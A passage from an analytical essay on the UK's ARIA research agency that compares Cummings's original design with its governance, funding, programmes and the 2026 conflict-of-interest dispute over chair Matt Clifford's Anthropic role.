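Cummings gave no source for this story, and parts of it look exaggerated. The project cost about $2 billion over several years, when American output was more than $200 billion a year, so the total was closer to 1% of a single year's output. There were also formal contracts. The chemical company DuPont, which built the plutonium plant at Hanford, worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, so in that case the contract kept profits down. The project was also secret, and the Secretary of War persuaded Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating wartime waste, not to examine it, so few people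 could have found corruption while it was happening.

Even if Groves's accounts were spotless, the case would show only that loose rules need not lead to corruption, not how often they do. Monaghan pointed out that the Manhattan Project had a specific target, whereas ARIA would not. Cummings answered that ARPA's computing office and PARC had been just as free and had also had little or no corruption. But PARC was spending Xerox's money, so it is a poor guide to public spending. By contrast, when the British government bought a lot of protective equipment without the usual competition in 2020, it was accused of favouritism.

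MPs examining the bill in April 2021 asked past and current leaders of DARPA about Cummings's phrase "extreme freedom". Its former director Regina Dugan replied that DARPA has oversight, regulations and open competitions, according to the transcript in Street Guide's *Parliamentary Debate*. Peter Highnam, then one of the agency's leaders, said that projects need a proper case, ways of measuring progress and independent evaluation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2021). DARPA has produced a great deal under these rules, so it is hard to believe that every one of them would ruin a research agency, although Cummings could say that this is the later, more bureaucratic DARPA, which he never wanted to copy.

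The Act contains some safeguards. The government's auditor examines ARIA's accounts every year, the ombudsman can investigate the agency, and ministers can make rules about conflicts of interest. An amendment proposed in the Lords would have made ARIA report any money it gave to companies on the register of political donors. It did not become law, which is a pity, because it would have taken ARIA very little time and addressed the most obvious suspicion.

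### Freedom of information

Cummings did not mention freedom of information (FOI) in his evidence, but it became one of the main disputes over the bill. Butler raised it with Kwarteng straight after Cummings's evidence, and Kwarteng said that annual accounts and reports to Parliament would provide plenty of transparency. Those documents contain what ARIA chooses or is required to disclose, whereas an FOI request lets an outsider ask about something else, such as why a particular company got a grant.

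The case for exempting ARIA from freedom of information (FOI) law is that a small staff would lose time to requests, and that programme directors might become more cautious if they expected strangers to read their emails. But mySociety's *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022) points out that FOI law already exempts certain kinds of information. The charity found very few other public bodies with an explicit exclusion, among them the Queen and MI5. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, also wanted ARIA included, according to the News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*.

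Labour's Chi Onwurah proposed an amendment in committee in April 2021 to bring ARIA under freedom of information (FOI) law, without success. The closest vote came in the Lords on 14 December, when a similar amendment from the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones lost by 126 to 134, according to Parliament's record of the division. Clement-Jones and others also tabled an amendment to put ARIA back under procurement rules. The procurement exemption has a clear purpose, because ARIA was meant to buy things quickly. The case for the FOI exclusion is weaker. It saves some work, but it makes suspicions of cronyism harder to disprove, and an agency that expects most of its projects to fail needs public trust more than most. ARIA must still answer requests for environmental information, as a minister confirmed in Westminster Brief's *ARIA* (2025).

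### Why not reform UKRI instead?

Monaghan also asked why anyone would respond to a badly run funding system by creating a new agency with perhaps 1% of the money. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, similarly suggested that Cummings had not been ambitious enough. Cummings largely agreed that the rest of the system mattered more. He wanted ministers and Leyser to report regularly to MPs on how much bureaucracy they had removed, and the government to make universities cut their own paperwork in return for more money. But he saw no need to choose between these reforms and ARIA.

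UKRI did not cause all of its own problems. Mark Walport, its former chief executive, complained to the committee about government "micromanagement" and asked for more independence, according to Research Professional News' *Mark Walport of UKRI wants more freedom from ministers for research councils*. If ministers and the Treasury were causing much of the trouble, giving UKRI some of ARIA's freedoms would have helped far more researchers than ARIA could.

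That would also have been much harder to get through Whitehall. The Treasury had already resisted a law to exempt one small agency, and it would hardly have agreed to exempt the main research funder first. Cummings could get a small agency. Phillips hopes that other funders can eventually copy whatever works at ARIA, but the Act doesn't require them to, so someone in government would have to want it.

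## How far ARIA has matched Cummings's design, 2022 to 2026

Ministers first appointed Peter Highnam, the deputy director of DARPA, to run ARIA in February 2022, but he withdrew that spring before starting the job. In July they chose Ilan Gur, a materials scientist and entrepreneur who had been a programme director at ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of ARPA. Matt Clifford became chair the same month. He had a background in commercialising technology and had served on the council of Innovate UK, the government's business innovation agency, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*.

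The people Cummings had named to MPs, Nielsen, Hsu and Gowers, are researchers, whereas Gur and Clifford had spent most of their careers turning research into companies. Kathleen Fisher, who succeeded Gur in February 2026, is closer to the ARPA tradition, as a computer scientist who once led DARPA's Information Innovation Office, a distant successor to Licklider's office. But Highnam, Gur and Fisher all came from American agencies that manage research much more closely than Licklider did, and ARIA has turned out to work in a similar way to those agencies.

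The board is more than twice the size Cummings wanted. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists eight non-executives and four executives at the end of March 2026, including Kate Bingham, who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce that Cummings admired. The board's size matters less than he feared, because the board does not choose the research. Programme directors choose what to fund and the chief executive approves it. Clifford told a Commons hearing in September 2025 that ARIA would probably be a lot less successful if the board got involved in individual programmes (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). Gur said that he and the 16 programme directors could sit around a table and explain every decision.

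Ministers control pay, but they have not kept it low either. Fisher's salary is between £380,000 and £385,000 a year, and she can also earn a performance payment.

### How the programmes work

A programme director joins ARIA for three to five years to design a programme and pick the teams that will carry it out. Clifford described the job as a mixture of chief executive, venture capitalist and lead researcher. He had worried that only half of the first eight directors would end up with a programme, but all of them did.

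ARIA likes to hire people who are willing to change fields, and it told its second group of directors to develop at least one idea besides the one they arrived with. Jacques Carolan, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing, now funds 19 teams to build tools for treating brain disorders. Jenny Read, a vision scientist, expected to work on robot vision but decided that robot hardware needed more attention.

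ARIA follows Cummings's design most closely in how it selects projects. Its outside peer reviewers only advise. Gur told MPs about reviewers who could not believe that ARIA might turn down the best person in a field, and directors who preferred a postdoc's idea anyway.

ARIA's directors also get sums close to the £50 million Cummings had in mind, but he wanted to be able to give one visionary that much every year for a decade. An ARIA director usually gets up to about £50 million in total and divides it among many teams. Some get more. Carolan has £69 million, and in its list of planned contracts ARIA (2025) set aside £55 million for 10 to 15 projects on the genetics of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy.

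The teams also have much less security than Licklider's researchers did. Directors review every project each quarter, and ARIA can stop paying at 60 days' notice. Suraj Bramhavar, who runs a programme on cheaper AI hardware, decided within six months that two of his projects were not what he had thought, and took steps to close them.

Allison Gardner, a Labour MP and former researcher, told Gur and Clifford that this sounded like the short-term funding scientists already suffer from. Three years may be just long enough to get new apparatus working. Gur replied that a successful programme could lead to a second and a third. Clifford said that if nobody else wanted to fund the work after three to five years, ARIA had failed to interest the people who might use it. His answer makes sense for a technology that is nearly ready for investors, but works less well for something like Licklider's network,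 which depended on public money for much longer.

Steven Chu, the physicist who set up ARPA-E as US energy secretary, defends quarterly reviews. He told Grove (2026), in *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*, that "if you haven't done anything in three months, something is wrong". ARPA-E's managers used the reviews to make researchers tackle the hardest part of a problem first, and a team whose project failed could apply again without the failure counting against it. This is a good way to run a portfolio of engineering projects, but it is very different from Kay's "visions rather than goals". ARIA has adopted the hands-on version of the ARPA model that Azoulay and colleagues describe, so even a great success at ARIA would not show that Cummings was right about the looser version.

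The Safeguarded AI programme changed considerably after it began. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to use mathematics to guarantee how AI would behave when controlling physical systems such as factories or the electricity grid. One project, by the University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca, is about letting AI control the manufacture of medicines. During 2025–26 ARIA redirected parts of the programme towards technical foundations and tools. Clifford said ARIA had made "bold revisions" to keep up with the fast pace of AI.

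Cummings had warned ARIA off AI, calling it a "buzzword", but much of the agency's work now involves it. Besides Safeguarded AI, ARIA is funding cheaper AI hardware, secure interactions between AI agents, and 12 short projects on AI systems that plan and run experiments. This is probably less of a departure from his design than it seems, because he objected to ministers picking fashionable subjects, and at ARIA the directors chose most of these. The field has also changed enormously since 2021.

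### Money, and how freely ARIA can spend it

ARIA has kept the "empty business case". Gur told MPs that ARIA has one approved business case and does not ask its sponsor department or the Treasury for permission to start each programme. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative former minister, found this hard to believe, because other public bodies draw their money in instalments and officials often use each drawdown to interfere. Clifford said that ARIA also draws its money in instalments and explains what it is for, but that nobody has to approve the request. The Treasury had not sought savings from ARIA either.

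This is a considerable but not very secure victory for Cummings and Phillips. Clifford credited civil servants who had respected the spirit of the Act as well as its wording. Officials under more financial pressure might interpret the Act less generously.

ARIA spent slowly at first. It spent £30.7 million in 2024–25, including £16.5 million on research. Gur said he had expected this, since ARIA pays for three-to-five-year programmes as the work gets done. Clifford blamed notice periods, since ARIA could not legally exist until it had a finance chief, and the one it wanted had to give very long notice at her old job. Spending rose to £152.3 million in 2025–26, and by the end of that year ARIA had 15 programmes and £514.1 million in active funding agreements.

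ARIA spent £31.7 million less than its limit for 2025–26. It says it does not try to spend up to the limit, because directors need to be able to stop projects and move money. That is a healthy attitude in a public body, as long as the Treasury doesn't treat the unspent money as proof that ARIA can manage with less.

The government has so far increased ARIA's funding. The original budget was £800 million over five years, or £160 million a year. Grove reports that ARIA will receive £1.2 billion over the next four years, with annual spending reaching £400 million by 2030. That is still roughly a tenth of the £3–5 billion a year that Cummings thought possible. DARPA's budget is about $4 billion a year.

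ARIA is also taking on more of the staff and procedures of an ordinary public body. Its staff grew from 53 to 86 in a year, and it is recruiting four more senior executives, among them a "chief translation officer" to get research into use. It sets diversity targets for the people its directors consult, and it reports its water consumption to Parliament. None of this is very burdensome by itself. But Emily Darlington, a Labour MP who had helped to set up the Technology Strategy Board, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the board's founders had also looked at DARPA and tried to build in a taste for risk. She thought it had not lasted as the board turned into Innovate UK. Clifford replied that ARIA's appetite for risk is written into law and that its board really governs. ARIA's managers seem to take the danger seriously, since they list losing their culture of risk-taking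 among the agency's top three strategic risks.

### How anyone would know whether it works

Grove concludes that Cummings's core idea has survived several changes of prime minister "remarkably unscathed". That seems right about the rules and the choice of research, but less right about the method. Cummings does not seem to have published a considered assessment of ARIA since it opened.

Nobody yet knows whether the research will succeed. Gur thinks a single breakthrough on the scale of ChatGPT or the weight-loss drug Ozempic would justify the whole investment, and Clifford says ARIA should not start a programme unless its success alone would justify the agency's existence. Phillips worries that the budget may be too small for anyone to tell success from failure.

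Some rough arithmetic supports him. Gur expected ARIA to open between 12 and 20 research areas in its first decade. If it opened 20, and each had a 5% chance of a breakthrough on that scale, even a well-run ARIA would have more than a one-in-three chance of producing none. A badly run one could also get lucky. Phillips's solution, to have experienced technologists judge the quality of ARIA's people and bets, avoids this problem, but only if the government picks judges who are willing to criticise ARIA bluntly.

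For now, ARIA measures new research communities, new technical capabilities and flows of capital. Pippy James, now its deputy chief executive, told Grove that 15 companies had started through ARIA and another nine had set up a UK headquarters after dealing with it. Chu used a similar measure at ARPA-E, where private money tended to follow the agency's grants within months. He thinks this helped save ARPA-E when President Trump tried to eliminate its budget.

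Kealey draws the opposite lesson from public money going to companies. He fears that ARIA's grants will crowd out private research, and he finds it extraordinary that the government set ARIA up without a cost-benefit model. Counting start-ups can't show whether he is right about crowding out, because the count doesn't show what the same founders and investors would have done without ARIA. His objection about the cost-benefit model is less persuasive, because any such model would have rested on invented probabilities. But ARIA could do more to make comparisons possible, for example by tracking what happens to the good applicants it rejects.

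George Freeman, who had backed ARIA as a minister, told Grove that ARIA must account to ministers and Parliament for its strategy and performance. He wanted its chair and board to appear before select committees. Clifford and Gur had already given evidence to peers in November 2024, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Upcoming events*, and to MPs the following September. Gur enjoyed the second hearing but hoped such sessions would not be too frequent, since breakthroughs take years. Freeman made a stronger point when he again raised ARIA's lack of a customer like the Pentagon.

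### Openness and climate cooling

In 2021 Chi Onwurah had tried to bring ARIA under FOI law. In September 2025, as chair of the Commons committee, she reminded Clifford that DARPA is subject to the American equivalent. He replied that ARIA was radically transparent by choice, and that an ARIA covered by FOI but less open in practice would be worse. That may be true, but nobody was proposing to make ARIA less open in exchange for FOI coverage.

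Outsiders can still request information from ARIA under the Environmental Information Regulations. When peers asked about one of its climate programmes in July 2025, a minister said that ARIA publishes its responses to all such requests, according to Westminster Brief. One peer replied that Labour's front bench had supported an amendment on FOI when in opposition. The responses can contain little information. When somebody asked for evidence that the agency was meeting its legal duty on biodiversity, ARIA's *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request* (2025) enclosed the annual report and cited a page in it. It is also odd that a member of the public can demand documents about ARIA's climate work but has no similar right for most of its work on brains or AI.

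ARIA has faced the most public anger over its climate work. It is spending £57 million to examine whether people could deliberately cool the planet, an idea that alarmed some citizens. ARIA responded by publishing the proposals and contracts. It also created an oversight committee of international experts, who can see all the project information and voice concerns in public without permission.

Gardner asked whether the committee could stop a project, and Gur said it could not. He argued a committee with a veto would become conservative and settle on the lowest common denominator. Cummings had said much the same about committees that award grants. The argument is weaker for a committee overseeing experiments, because a bad experiment could harm people who never agreed to it, while a bad grant mostly wastes money. Still, the experts can criticise ARIA publicly at any time, which gives them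 real influence because the agency depends on public trust. The science secretary also defended ARIA's independence during the row, which Clifford regarded as a crucial test of its mandate.

### American partners

ARIA pays outside organisations, its "activation partners", to help researchers build prototypes, start companies and find investors. It spent £17.7 million on them in 2025–26. On 8 September 2026 Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked Fisher at a Lords hearing why most of them were based in the United States. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports Drayson's fear that they would become "acquisition partners", helping investors abroad take the best of ARIA's intellectual property.

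Fisher replied that these were world-class investors who had to establish UK operations and put all the money into the UK. She thought a young company's survival mattered more than where its investment came from, and that persuading companies to stay was a job for the whole British system.

ARIA's terms address part of the complaint. The partners must do their contracted work in Britain, and they can't put ARIA's money into their own venture funds. But the terms don't cover Drayson's main worry, which was what happens later, when a successful company needs far more capital or receives a foreign offer. Peers had raised the same worry over the bill. Fisher is probably right that ARIA can't fix this by itself, because an agency with a few hundred million pounds a year will not change where the world's venture capital is.

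She was more willing to admit a problem with how funding was distributed within Britain, telling peers, "We are not where we want to be." London and the east of England, which includes Cambridge, received 59% of ARIA's research awards by value in 2025–26, and the West Midlands received 1%.

### Matt Clifford and Anthropic

The most serious dispute over ARIA's governance has been about its chair, Clifford. In 2025, ministers had reappointed him until August 2030. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he intended to join Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. According to a letter from Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, officials considered whether Clifford could do both jobs and agreed safeguards in August. Under these safeguards, he would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and could not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company.

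The job became public on 2 September. Two days later, in a letter to the government, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah wrote that his remaining chair of a body that funds so much AI research was "a clear conflict of interest". She described the new post as a global lobbying role, and asked what assessment officials had made and whether any conflict was too serious to manage by recusal.

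Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. He said he did not want the job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). Onwurah called his decision right but said important questions remained. At the Lords hearing the day after, Fisher said she understood the concern and that ARIA had played no part in the decision to let him keep both roles.

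At the government's request, Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November, under stricter terms. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. On 18 September, McDonald wrote that the department would begin arrangements to appoint a successor, but did not name one.

Onwurah was right that the chair's conflict of interest was too large to manage by recusal. AI had become so central to ARIA that a chair who left the room whenever a decision might help an AI company would have missed much of the board's work. The chair also has more power than an ordinary member, including over the appointment of executives. The arguments for the original arrangement were that the chair does not choose grants and that other board members also work for technology companies. Max Jaderberg, for instance, is chief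 AI officer of Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The safeguards came from the ordinary code of conduct for public boards, which is awkward for Cummings's design. Officials applied the code in private and judged it sufficient, but the arrangement lasted only four days after it became public. ARIA's own rules were also incomplete. In September 2025 Gur had told Malthouse that ARIA was still drafting its policy on programme directors who leave to join organisations they have funded.

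AI companies want to hire the kind of people Cummings wanted to run ARIA, so an agency built on his principles will keep facing conflicts of interest like Clifford's. ARIA could set clear rules about outside jobs without slowing its grants.
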